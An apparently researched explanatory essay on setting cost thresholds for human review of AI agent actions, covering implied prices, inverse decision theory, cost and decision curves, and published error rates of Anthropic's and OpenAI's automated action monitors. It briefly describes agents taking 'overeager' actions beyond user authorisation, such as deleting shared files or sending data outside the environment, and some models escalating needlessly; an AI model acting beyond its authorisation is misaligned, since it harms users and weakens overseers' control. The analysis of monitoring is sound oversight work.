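Two groups out of three think the leak is worse than misleading customers, two think misleading customers is worse than the outage, and two think the outage is worse than the leak. The majority view goes round in a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy four modest conditions together:

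- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- It respects unanimous preferences.
- It ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two.
- It does not let one person dictate the result.

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't rule out combining information about how strongly people feel. But points avoid the problem only if one person's points are comparable with another's. In swing weighting, everyone gives 100 points to the harm they most want to remove, so the same score can describe a harm that would ruin one person and a harm that would barely annoy another. Dollars are a common unit, but people with more money can offer more. Groups with different rankings can still agree on a particular review, which is often enough for an approval rule.

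### A threshold for each group

The British guide recommends recording any disagreement that discussion can't resolve, then testing whether it changes the result. In its worked example, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60%, while lowering two others, moves the best option to second place. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) found a similar effect for AI policies. Equal weights on harm, cost and participants' preferences tended to favour one or two fairly cheap measures, while putting more weight on harm favoured the package that was by far the most expensive.

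The firm can do this test by pricing the outage separately for each group, then calculating a threshold from each group's weights. Suppose patients who depend on their equipment give 100 points to the outage, 80 to misled customers and 20 to the leak. An outage is far more dangerous for these patients than for other customers. If it costs them $5,000 an hour, the harm of misleading one customer is priced at $400. At $1,000 an hour, that price would be only $80, and these patients would seem to mind being misled less than other customers do.

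The table assumes that each review costs $5 and the reviewer makes no mistakes. The managers judge on behalf of customers in general, so their prices, like those of most customers, are based on $1,000 an hour.

| Group | Points for leak, outage, misled customers | Price per record | Threshold for the file of 5,000 | Price per misled customer | Threshold for a message to one customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
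| Most customers | 100, 40, 60 | $10 | 1 in 10,000 | $150 | 3.3% |
| Dependent patients | 20, 100, 80 | $4 | 1 in 4,000 | $400 | 1.25% |
| Managers | 100, 50, 25 | $8 | 1 in 8,000 | $50 | 10% |

If the chance of sending the file to the wrong person is 1 in 1,000, all three groups would want a review, but they disagree about when to review messages. Averaging their prices gives $200 per misled customer, so a $5 review is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above a threshold of 2.5%. The agent could therefore skip review for a message with a 2% chance of being wrong, even if it was going to a dependent patient, for whom the expected loss is $8. The firm can solve this by using the dependent patients' threshold for messages to them and a higher one for everybody else.

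That leaves messages to other customers. If one has a 5% chance of being wrong, a review prevents an expected loss of $7.50 at the customers' price but only $2.50 at the managers'. The customers know more about how much they lose when they are misled, so the managers should use the customers' price unless they have evidence that it is too high. They could look for that evidence in the firm's records of what misled customers have lost.

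## Reading the prices implied by existing approval rules

Most operators have approval rules long before anyone estimates a loss. Break-even analysis can recover a rule's implied price, which is the value of a harm that would make that rule the cheapest one. If a rule requires review of every action with an error probability above p*, its implied price is c / (d × p*). By this formula, the hypothetical medical equipment firm's 1% rule for cancellations implies a price of $500.

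Many rules set a dollar limit instead of a probability. Suppose the firm requires approval for refunds above $100. It recovers half of any wrong refund, so a wrong $100 refund costs it $50. If a review costs $5 and reviewers make no mistakes, the limit is right if 10% of refunds near $100 are wrong.

If the firm's records show that only 2% are wrong, the loss would have to be $250 to justify the limit. Either a wrong refund does another $200 of harm, perhaps by attracting fraud, or the limit is too low and should be $500. The implied price also depends on how many errors reviewers catch. The last column uses the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers:

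| Share of refunds near $100 that are wrong | Implied loss, perfect reviewers | Implied loss, 13.6% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $368 |
| 5% | $100 | $735 |
| 2% | $250 | $1,838 |

A single decision gives only an upper or lower limit on the price. If a manager orders a review of a cancellation with a 2% chance of being wrong, avoiding a wrong cancellation must be worth at least $250 to that manager. If the manager lets another cancellation with a 0.5% chance of being wrong through without review, avoiding the error must be worth at most $1,000. More decisions about cancellations with chances between 0.5% and 2% would narrow the range.

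### Why only doubtful cases help

Inverse decision theory is the general method for inferring someone's priorities from choices like these. An observer who knows the probabilities in each case looks for the point where the person's decisions switch, which shows how bad the person considers one kind of mistake relative to the other. The method's inventors applied it to doctors' treatment decisions, and *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyzes how much an observer can learn from it.

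The firm can't learn a manager's prices from refunds that are obviously owed or obviously fraudulent, because managers with different prices would decide them the same way. Similarly, neither an official who puts public health first nor one who puts freedom of movement first would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test came back negative. They would differ over a traveller with some symptoms and no test result. Laidlaw and Russell proved that if every case is certain, no method can recover a person's priorities, however many decisions the observer sees.

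They also calculated how many decisions are enough. To locate the threshold to within ε, with a probability δ of failing, an observer needs about

ln(2/δ) / (f × ε)

decisions, where f measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If the refunds' error probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, f is 1, and 184 decisions locate the threshold to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. For a threshold of 12.5%, that puts the implied loss between $34 and $48. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the firm needs about 1,840 decisions.

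When the firm counts only the patient's losses, the threshold for cancellations is 0.33%, so an estimate accurate only to within two percentage points would be useless. Locating the threshold to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 3,700 decisions at the same density, and the implied price could still be anywhere from about $1,150 to $2,140.

An observer can infer a person's priorities even if the person decides imperfectly. Laidlaw and Russell consider an emergency doctor who uses only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat a heart attack. An observer who knows this can calculate the probabilities from those two measurements alone and recover the doctor's priorities from about as many decisions as before. If the observer doesn't know what the doctor ignores, recovering them takes more data and further assumptions. Similarly, a manager who looks only at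 the size of a refund may seem erratic to someone with the full order history, yet be consistent given what the manager saw.

### The price implied by Anthropic's automated check

The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking. A second stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged and releases most of it. Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together:

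| Design | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Overeager actions go beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to tidy up. By adding the second stage, Anthropic accepted more missed actions in return for fewer false blocks, which implies a limit on the price of a miss.

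Suppose the check runs on a million actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The second stage lets through 104 more dangerous actions and avoids about 80,900 false blocks. Using it is worthwhile only if a missed dangerous action costs less than about 780 times as much as a false block. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, that limit rises to about 7,800 times.

The choice to have a check at all gives a lower limit. Compared with no check, the two stages stop 830 of the 1,000 dangerous actions and block about 4,000 safe ones, so a missed harm must cost at least 4.8 times as much as a false block. These ratios are our calculation, and they leave out the cost of running the check:

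| Share of checked actions that are dangerous | Lowest implied cost of a miss, in false blocks | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 77 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 | 780 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 48 | 7,800 |

If a false block costs 10 cents (an invented figure), the highest price in the middle row is $78. That is far too low for a deleted production database, but it applies to the average overeager action, and many of those may be easy to undo.

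A false block may also cost more than the single retry it usually causes, because Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. With the fast filter alone, a session would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with 5,000 with both stages. Users interrupted that often might go back to bypassing the checks, which would make false blocks a safety problem too. Anthropic could therefore have chosen the second stage even if it put a very high price on missed harms.

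The estimates of missed actions come from only 52 real examples, so the gap between the two designs is five or six actions. The upper limit at 1 in 1,000 would be about 1,400 if the gap were three actions and about 530 if it were eight. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on those examples, which probably makes the filter look better than it is and the upper limit too low. The assumed share of dangerous actions matters most, because each tenfold change in it moves both limits about tenfold.

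The limits also depend on the type of harm. In 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the user's environment, the filter missed 1.8% and the two stages together missed 5.7%. If 1 action in 1,000 were such an attempt, the upper limit would be about 2,100 false blocks. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, but its August 2026 announcement doesn't include a new rate of false blocks on ordinary work, so the newer version's implied price is unknown.

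OpenAI has a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, and stopped 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, using this check instead of none implies that a miss costs at least ten times as much as a false block. This lower limit is twice the one for Anthropic's check, but the two don't show how much each company cares about harm relative to the other, because the companies used different test cases and OpenAI's check examines only the actions that leave a restricted environment, about 7% of the total in its example.

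### The prices implied by language models' choices

An agent that decides when to ask a person also has an implied price. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured it in eight language models. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for the case at hand, varied that accuracy, and fitted a line to the results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

If the model is minimising cost, its implied cost ratio is 1 divided by the error rate at that point. The dollar column assumes a $5 review:

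| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost ratio | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 | $11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 | $11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 | $26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 | $33 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 | $56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 | $63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None | None |

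The last two models would escalate more than half the time even if they were certain to be right, and no finite price can justify that. Models from the same family also differed widely. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini were 38 points apart, and the two Qwen models were 25 points apart. An operator that replaces a model with a larger or smaller one from the same family may therefore change its approval policy without noticing.

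If a wrong refund loses $40 and a review costs $5, the invented firm needs 87.5% confidence to skip the review. GPT-5-mini's default would let through refunds with up to a 47% chance of being wrong, an expected loss of up to $18.80 each. GPT-5-nano's default would escalate some refunds that weren't worth reviewing. Nobody had told the models what an error cost, so nobody chose the prices these defaults imply.

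Stating the price helped some models more than others. The two researchers told models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold, then counted how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
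| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation worked better. When given the accuracy, the trained model chose correctly in nearly every test, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. Otherwise it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of 4 it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

The calculation is complicated by a model's probability estimates, because an agent that acts too readily may undervalue errors or may just estimate a low chance of making one. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore asked models for the probability of a disease separately from their decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then found the relative weights on a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained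 the decisions. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* uses the same approach for emergency referrals. If a model refers patients whenever the chance of an emergency is above 5%, its decisions imply that a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as a needless referral.

A rule with three options has two thresholds, and each implies a price. Suppose the hypothetical firm's agent issues a refund when the chance that the refund is wrong is below 10%, asks a person when it is between 10% and 60%, and refuses when it is above 60%. The lower threshold implies that a wrong refund costs $50, or as much as ten reviews. The upper threshold implies that refusing a customer who was owed the money costs $12.50, or as much as 2.5 reviews. If the firm thinks wrongful refusals are worse than that, it should raise the 60% limit.

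An operator has to find these prices by testing what the agent does, not by asking the model. Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four kinds of medical diagnosis and found that all four struggled to describe the costs that explained their decisions. The models also struggled to adopt costs stated in a prompt.

### Precedents in safety regulation and road traffic

Economists have long looked for implied prices in public policy. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected American cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths:

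| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxins | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

At these medians, the money that saves one year of life through toxin control would save about 147 years through medical care. Individual measures ranged from saving money overall to costing more than $10 billion per year of life saved. However, a measure's cost shows what society is willing to pay only if somebody adopts the measure, and the list covers any strategy that economists had analysed, adopted or not. Toxin controls may also have benefits besides preventing deaths, such as less illness or cleaner rivers.

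Speed limits trade people's time against their safety, which is closer to the trade-off in an approval rule. In 1987, the US government allowed states to raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that the change raised speeds by about 3.5% and fatality rates by about 35%. In the 21 states they analysed, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death.

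At the average wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. States that chose the higher speed limit must have thought the time saved was worth more than the lives lost, so $1.54 million is an upper bound on how much they valued a statistical life. Sampling error might be about a third of that figure. The assumed value of time matters just as much. If an hour of travel is worth half the wage, as an older federal memorandum assumed for local personal trips, the upper bound falls to $770,000.

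The calculation also assumes that the states knew how many deaths to expect. A legislature that expected a 10% rise in fatality rates could have voted for the new limit even if it valued life far more highly than the calculation implies.

### Habit, poor information and skill

The same problem affects approval rules. A manager may have copied the invented firm's $100 refund limit from an old rule for human clerks, or may have believed that 10% of refunds were wrong when the true share was 2%. In the second case, the implied price would be $50 using the manager's belief and $250 using the true share, and only the $50 would reflect what the manager cared about.

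Differences in skill can look like differences in priorities. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) studied more than a million records from pre-pregnancy check-ups in China. Doctors' assessments of which pregnancies were high-risk predicted birth defects with about 80% accuracy. Fewer than 5% of births were abnormal, so calling every pregnancy low-risk would have been right 95% of the time. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the doctors were poor at predicting defects or accepted many false alarms to avoid missing a defect.

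Averaging over several reviewers adds another distortion. Suppose a lenient reviewer at the firm catches 50% of wrong refunds and stops 5% of correct ones, while an equally skilled but stricter colleague catches 90% and stops 45%. Their averages are 70% and 25%. A reviewer with the same skill who stopped 25% of correct refunds might catch 80% of wrong ones, so the average makes both look less skilled than they are. Feng and colleagues warn that studies comparing an algorithm with the average doctor can make this mistake. A threshold calculated from the pooled decisions would also give a price that neither reviewer used.

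Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) tried to separate skill from priorities among radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*. They estimated that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. Less skilled radiologists therefore diagnose pneumonia on weaker evidence, because they are less able to tell which patients have it. Someone who looked only at how much evidence each radiologist required would conclude that the less skilled ones worried more about missed cases. Variation in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions.

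The equivalent mistake with an approval rule is to ignore the catch rate. At a 13.6% catch rate, the firm's 1% rule for cancellations implies a loss of about $3,680, not $500. A manager who knows the reviewers miss most errors may set a high threshold and still care a great deal about patients.

### Finding inconsistent rules

An implied price is therefore weak evidence of what a harm is worth. It is more useful for comparing an operator's rules with each other. Suppose the invented firm has the following two rules, and again assume perfect reviewers and a $5 review:

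| Rule | Implied loss per error | The firm's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Review a cancellation if the chance of error exceeds 1% | $500 | $2,054 |
| Review an emailed patient record if the chance of error exceeds 0.1% | $5,000 | $330 |

The rules imply that a misdirected record is ten times worse than a wrong cancellation, but the firm estimates that the cancellation is about six times worse. The rules require a person to review an email with a 0.2% chance of error, which prevents an expected loss of $0.66. They let a cancellation with a 0.9% chance of error through unchecked, although reviewing it would prevent an expected loss of about $18.50.

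The firm could review the cancellation instead of the email at no extra cost. This would be an improvement as long as a wrong cancellation is at least 22% as bad as a misdirected record (0.2 divided by 0.9), which a manager can judge without trusting any of the dollar estimates.

Before changing a rule, the firm should check whether the two kinds of review cost the same and catch the same share of errors. If checking an email address takes a reviewer 20 seconds and no customer has to wait, the review costs about $0.33, and the implied loss for a misdirected record falls from $5,000 to about $333. The email rule would then be about right, and the firm would need to change only the cancellation rule.

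The same comparison can reveal unequal treatment. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating a doctor's threshold separately for patients with and without insurance. If the firm's managers reviewed insured patients' cancellations when the chance of error was above 0.5%, but uninsured patients' only when it was above 1%, they would be pricing the same harm at $1,000 for one group and $500 for the other. Comparing review rates could miss this, because uninsured patients might have more doubtful cancellations and so be reviewed just as often. The firm would have to justify the gap by a difference in the harm, such as one group's greater dependence on the equipment, or use one threshold for both.

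## How far the review rate moves when prices change

Most disagreement among the managers of the hypothetical medical equipment firm about what each of their agent's mistakes costs would not change which actions they want reviewed. Suppose one manager puts the loss from a wrong action at L₁ and another puts it at a higher figure, L₂. The first wants a review when an action's error probability is above c/(dL₁), and the second when it is above c/(dL₂). They therefore disagree only about actions whose error probability lies between these two thresholds.

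### Which actions switch

With perfect reviewers, the threshold for reviewing a refund is a 12.5% chance of being wrong if the firm recovers half the money and 6.25% if it recovers nothing. In the example with 1,000 refunds, 900 have a 2% chance of being wrong and 100 have a 30% chance. No refund falls between the thresholds, so the firm doesn't need to know how much money it recovers to decide which ones to review. The 100 riskier refunds would stop being worth reviewing only if the loss from a wrong refund fell below $17, and the other 900 would become worth reviewing only if it rose above $250.

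The price of the customer file has a much wider range, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is above the threshold at either end.

Cancelled deliveries are different because all but $80 of the patient's $1,500 loss is the price of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, at a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million. The range from half to double this VSL includes both the US environmental agency's $10.7 million and the $26 million that the product safety commission briefly proposed for a child. At the average error rate of 1.1%, a review is worthwhile anywhere in this range. But an agent that can tell routine cancellations from doubtful ones will give them very different probabilities of error. Some of these will fall between the thresholds for the halved and doubled VSL, where the choice of VSL determines whether a review is worthwhile.

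| Action | Range of loss | Thresholds | Share of actions that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $40 to $80 | 12.5% to 6.25% | None |
| Customer file | $50,000 to $3,995,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 799,000 | None |
| Cancellation, VSL halved or doubled | $790 to $2,920 | 0.63% to 0.17% | 12% |
| Cancellation, chance of death also ten times lower or higher | $151 to $28,480 | 3.3% to 0.018% | 70% |

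The last column for cancellations depends on how the agent's error probabilities are spread out.

### How fast the review rate responds

Suppose the share of actions with an error probability above p is

(p₀/p)ᵃ,

for any p above p₀, the lowest error probability of any action. The exponent a measures how quickly actions thin out as they get riskier. The operator reviews everything above the threshold p*, which is 1/(dR), where R is the cost ratio. Substituting p* for p gives

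review rate = (p₀dR)ᵃ.

A tenfold rise in the cost ratio R multiplies the review rate by 10ᵃ, until the threshold reaches p₀ and the operator reviews everything. Economists call a the elasticity of the review rate, because a 1% rise in R raises the rate by about a%. Doubling R doubles the rate if a is 1, but raises it by only about 15% if a is 0.2.

For the firm's cancellations, let p₀ be 0.0001 and a be 0.5 (invented figures). At a loss of $1,500, R is 300 and the review rate is the square root of 0.0001 × 300, or 17%. The next table changes one or two inputs at a time:

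| Case | Loss | Threshold | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $1,500 | 0.33% | 17% |
| VSL halved | $790 | 0.63% | 13% |
| VSL doubled | $2,920 | 0.17% | 24% |
| Chance of death 1 in 100,000 | $222 | 2.3% | 7% |
| Chance of death 1 in 1,000 | $14,280 | 0.035% | 53% |
| VSL halved, chance of death 1 in 100,000 | $151 | 3.3% | 5% |
| VSL doubled, chance of death 1 in 1,000 | $28,480 | 0.018% | 75% |
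| Reviewers catch 13.6% of errors | $1,500 | 2.5% | 6% |
| Full queue, so a review costs $12 | $1,500 | 0.8% | 11% |

The review rate doesn't quite double across a fourfold range in the value of a statistical life (VSL), the most controversial number in this calculation. Uncertainty about a factual question, how likely a wrong cancellation is to kill somebody, moves the rate from 7% to 53%. The catch rate also affects the review rate more than the VSL does. These figures count only the patient's losses, and adding the firm's own $554 would raise the base-case review rate from 17% to 20%.

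The firm can estimate *a* from its agent's logs by counting the cancellations above each of two risk levels. If 20% have more than a 0.25% chance of being wrong and 10% have more than a 1% chance, raising the risk level fourfold halves the share of cancellations above it, so *a* is 0.5. If the agent's probabilities are miscalibrated, this estimate would be wrong.

Real actions may not follow a smooth curve. The refunds come in two groups, so their review rate is 10% at any loss between $17 and $250 and jumps to 100% above $250. A firm could double its price within that range without changing the review rate, then raise it slightly past $250 and have to hire reviewers. Plotting the actual probabilities is safer than relying on the formula.

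The review rate given by the formula can't exceed 100%, and on some test sets it is already close to that. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) labelled 125 proposed actions by coding agents, chosen to be hard to judge, and set the cost of letting a forbidden action through at 50 times the cost of a needless review. The policy with the lowest total cost was to send almost everything to a person. Turan assumed the ratio of 50 without measuring it, and acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change the result. The result also depends on the mix of actions. About a quarter of them were forbidden, so the average risk was far above 2%, the level at which a ratio of 50 justifies review. In ordinary work, where dangerous actions are much rarer, the same ratio could justify reviewing only a few actions.

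### What a wrong price costs

A large change in the review rate may cost the operator little. The regret from a wrong price is the extra cost to the operator of using it instead of the right one. With perfect reviewers, skipping a needed review adds pL − c and doing an unneeded one adds c − pL, where L is the true loss. With imperfect reviewers, pdL replaces pL.

Suppose the firm uses a loss of $1,500 when the true loss is $2,920. Its review threshold is then 0.33%, so it lets through a cancellation with a 0.25% chance of being wrong. The expected loss is $7.30, so skipping the $5 review leaves the firm and its patients worse off by a combined $2.30 on average. For a cancellation just above the true threshold, the difference would be a fraction of a cent.

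Counting wrong decisions can be misleading. When given the accuracy of its predictions, the language model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained to weigh costs made one error. Acting and escalating had the same expected cost in that case, so the regret from the error was zero.

To find the regret for a whole year, the firm adds up these gaps for every cancellation between the threshold it used and the right one. When a is 0.5, the sum per cancellation simplifies to

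√(p₀c) × (√L_true − √L_used)² / √L_used,

as long as neither threshold is below p₀. For 2,000 cancellations a year and a price of $1,500, that gives:

| What is really true | True loss | Regret per year |
|---|---|---|
| VSL is half as high | $790 | $130 |
| VSL is twice as high | $2,920 | $270 |
| Chance of death is 1 in 100,000 | $222 | $660 |
| Chance of death is 1 in 1,000 | $14,280 | $7,530 |

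If the correct price is $1,500, the best rule costs about $3,160 a year in reviews and missed errors. Using a price twice or half as high adds only $210 to that, while using one ten times too high or too low adds about $2,560. A small pricing error adds little cost because it misroutes few actions, all of them close calls, whereas a large error misroutes many more, including some that weren't close.

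### What better information is worth

The firm can use the same arithmetic to decide which price to investigate. Suppose it considers three chances of death equally likely: 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The corresponding losses are $222, $1,500 and $14,280. Expected cost depends on the average loss, so the firm should use $5,334 and review 33% of cancellations. Using the middle loss of $1,500 instead would cost about $1,360 a year more on average, because it gives too little weight to the 1 in 1,000 case.

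Using the average price still loses the firm about $1,370 a year in expectation, compared with knowing the true chance of death. This expected regret equals the expected value of perfect information, which is the most the firm should pay each year to learn that chance. If the firm instead knew the chance of death but thought the true VSL was equally likely to be half, one or two times the official figure, perfect information about the VSL would be worth about $124 a year. Both amounts are upper limits on what real information is worth, because nobody can supply perfect information about either quantity.

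The firm would therefore be wasting its money on a consultant's report on the value of life, but spending a few days checking what happened to patients in past incidents might pay for itself. Asking patients at registration whether they depend on their equipment would be better still, since each answer would change the price for that patient.

### Cost curves

An operator may also have to choose between ways of sorting actions, such as two monitoring programs, before settling on a price. Which program is cheaper may depend on that price. Drummond and Holte (2006) devised a graph for this problem in *Cost Curves*. It shows how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups, performs at every combination of error costs and error frequency.

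For approvals, the two groups are "review" and "let through". Let m be the overall share of actions that are wrong. Missing a wrong action costs L − c more than reviewing it would have, and reviewing a right one costs c for nothing. The horizontal axis is

x = m(L − c) / [m(L − c) + (1 − m)c],

which runs from 0, where only needless reviews matter, to 1, where only missed errors matter. The vertical axis is the cost of the rule as a share of the cost of getting every decision wrong. Each rule is a straight line. It starts at the share of right actions that the rule sends to review and ends at the share of wrong actions that it misses.

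In the refund example, 48 of the 1,000 refunds are wrong. Reviewing only the 100 doubtful ones needlessly checks 70 of the 952 right refunds (7.4%) and misses 18 of the 48 wrong ones (37.5%), so its line rises from 0.074 to 0.375. The line for reviewing nothing rises from 0 to 1, and the line for reviewing everything falls from 1 to 0. The line for reviewing only the doubtful refunds is below both when x is between 0.105 and 0.712, which correspond to losses of $17 and $250, the same limits as before.

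Drummond and Holte call this interval the operating range, which is easy to overlook. They roughly reproduced a published experiment that compared ways of training classifiers on sonar data, using cost ratios up to 10 to 1. Classifiers trained with one method had an operating range of 0.28 to 0.75, which excluded the ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1. At those ratios, treating every case alike would have been cheaper than using any of these classifiers.

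If one rule's line is below another's everywhere, the first rule is cheaper at any prices, so the operator can choose it without estimating them. If the lines cross, the operator only needs to know which side of the crossing its prices are on. The vertical axis shows only relative cost, so the operator can't read dollar amounts off the graph.

### Decision curves

Medical researchers use a similar graph, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Its horizontal axis is the threshold itself. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it with the decision to take a prostate biopsy. A doctor who wants a biopsy whenever the risk of high-grade cancer exceeds 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The vertical axis is net benefit:

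true positives per patient − false positives per patient × t/(1 − t),

where t is the threshold. At 10%, each unnecessary biopsy cancels a ninth of a cancer found.

In the hypothetical study, 10% of the men have high-grade cancer. A test finds 40% of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9, or 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of zero at the same threshold. But a doctor with a threshold below about 6.9% would do better biopsying everyone than relying on the test, because it misses too many cancers.

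Vickers and colleagues draw the curve only up to a threshold of 20% because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. An operator can likewise limit its graph to the thresholds that matter, which for cancellations with a disputed VSL are 0.17% to 0.63%.

Decision curves and cost curves agree about which rule is best at any single threshold, but they can disagree when results are averaged over several thresholds. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) proved the single-threshold agreement for a closely related type of cost curve. A decision curve fixes the value of catching a positive case and varies the cost of a false alarm, while a cost curve fixes the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed case. Neither suits an operator whose review costs $5 at every threshold and whose loss is in dispute.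 Before averaging, that operator should convert net benefit to dollars by multiplying it at each threshold by L − c, the loss minus the review cost.

### Averaging over a plausible range

Two monitors may each be better over part of the plausible range of cost ratios, so the operator has to average over that range to choose between them. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) derives scores that average a classifier's cost over only the cost ratios someone considers plausible. The usual Brier score, which is the average squared error of a set of probabilities, gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 100%. Using accuracy, the most common measure at two of the three 2024 conferences the paper surveyed, amounts to assuming that both kinds of error cost the same.

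A breast cancer example from Flores and colleagues shows how much the range of thresholds can matter. Doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women above a certain risk, but sources put the cut-off at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The study compared four prediction models, one of them trained for a 2% cut-off. Over all thresholds, that model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best score, with an average cost about 18% lower. Moderate changes to the ends of the range did not alter the ranking.

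The average also depends on whether the firm gives equal weight to thresholds or to losses. If it gives equal weight to every threshold between 0.17% and 0.63%, the midpoint is 0.40%, which corresponds to a loss of about $1,240. If it gives equal weight to every loss between $790 and $2,920, the midpoint is $1,855. Weighting thresholds equally puts more weight on smaller losses, so a firm that thinks in dollars should assign its weights to dollar losses. Drummond and Holte recommend a rough probability distribution over the possible conditions when experts can supply one.

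### Stable rankings and unstable decisions

In their content moderation study, Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 of the cost of an undetected error. They found that varying this ratio did not change how the methods ranked. Their method, which combines several signs of uncertainty, cost less than three simple confidence rules for all seven language models they tested on text.

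On that evidence, an operator could be confident about which method to buy but still not know whether to use it. In the test with GPT-4o-mini, 150 answers were wrong. The reported costs imply that the new method caught about 100 of these errors with 148 reviews, while the best simple rule caught about 103 with 331. The new method therefore pays for itself if a review costs less than about 68% as much as an error, and the simple rule only if it costs less than about 31%. If a review costs 64% as much as an error, the new method barely pays for itself and the simple rule falls far short.

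Bachar and colleagues report a much larger saving, from $127 with no reviews to $38 with the new method. Their formula credits each caught error and also removes the charge for missing it, so it counts the same benefit twice. If the benefit is counted once, the cost with the new method is about $123. If an error were twice as expensive relative to a review, the method would save about a third of the cost of never reviewing. The choice of method would stay the same, but the decision to pay for reviewers would look much easier. Bachar and colleagues also acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity of the error and the reviewer's expertise, which a single ratio leaves out.

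### When errors compound

The review rate can also respond gradually when every action looks equally risky, if unreviewed errors build on each other. An agent that misreads a supplier's page, for example, may place forty bad orders before anyone notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds this effect to its small cost model. If s is the share of actions that the agent takes without review, the average cost per action is

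T(s) = c(1 − s) + hs(1 + βs).

Here h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action when almost everything else has a review, and β is how much that harm grows as the agent does more alone. Without compounding, β is zero and the earlier all-or-nothing result holds. With compounding, each extra unreviewed action makes the others more dangerous, and the cost is lowest at

s = (c − h) / (2βh),

if that is between 0 and 1. The book sets β at 1.5, so harm per action is two and a half times as high when the agent does everything alone. Its low-stakes agent should take 78% of actions alone and have people review about a fifth. The book describes this agent's harm as a third of the review cost, but the 78% comes from a ratio of 0.3. An exact third would give 67%.

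With a $5 review, the results are:

| Expected harm per unreviewed action | Review rate without compounding | Review rate with β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 0% | 22% |
| $4 | 0% | 92% |
| Over $5 | 100% | 100% |

Raising the price less than threefold moves the review rate from 22% to 92%. The rate is also sensitive to β. For the $1.50 agent, the best review rate is zero if β is below about 1.17 and 61% if β is 3.

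But the regret from ignoring compounding again varies by agent. For the $1.50 agent with β at 1.5, the best policy costs $3.64 per action and reviewing nothing costs $3.75, so an operator that ignores compounding loses 11 cents per action. For the $4 agent, reviewing nothing costs $10 per action, about twice the $4.96 of the best policy. Ignoring compounding is therefore expensive mainly when the harm per action is already close to the cost of a review.

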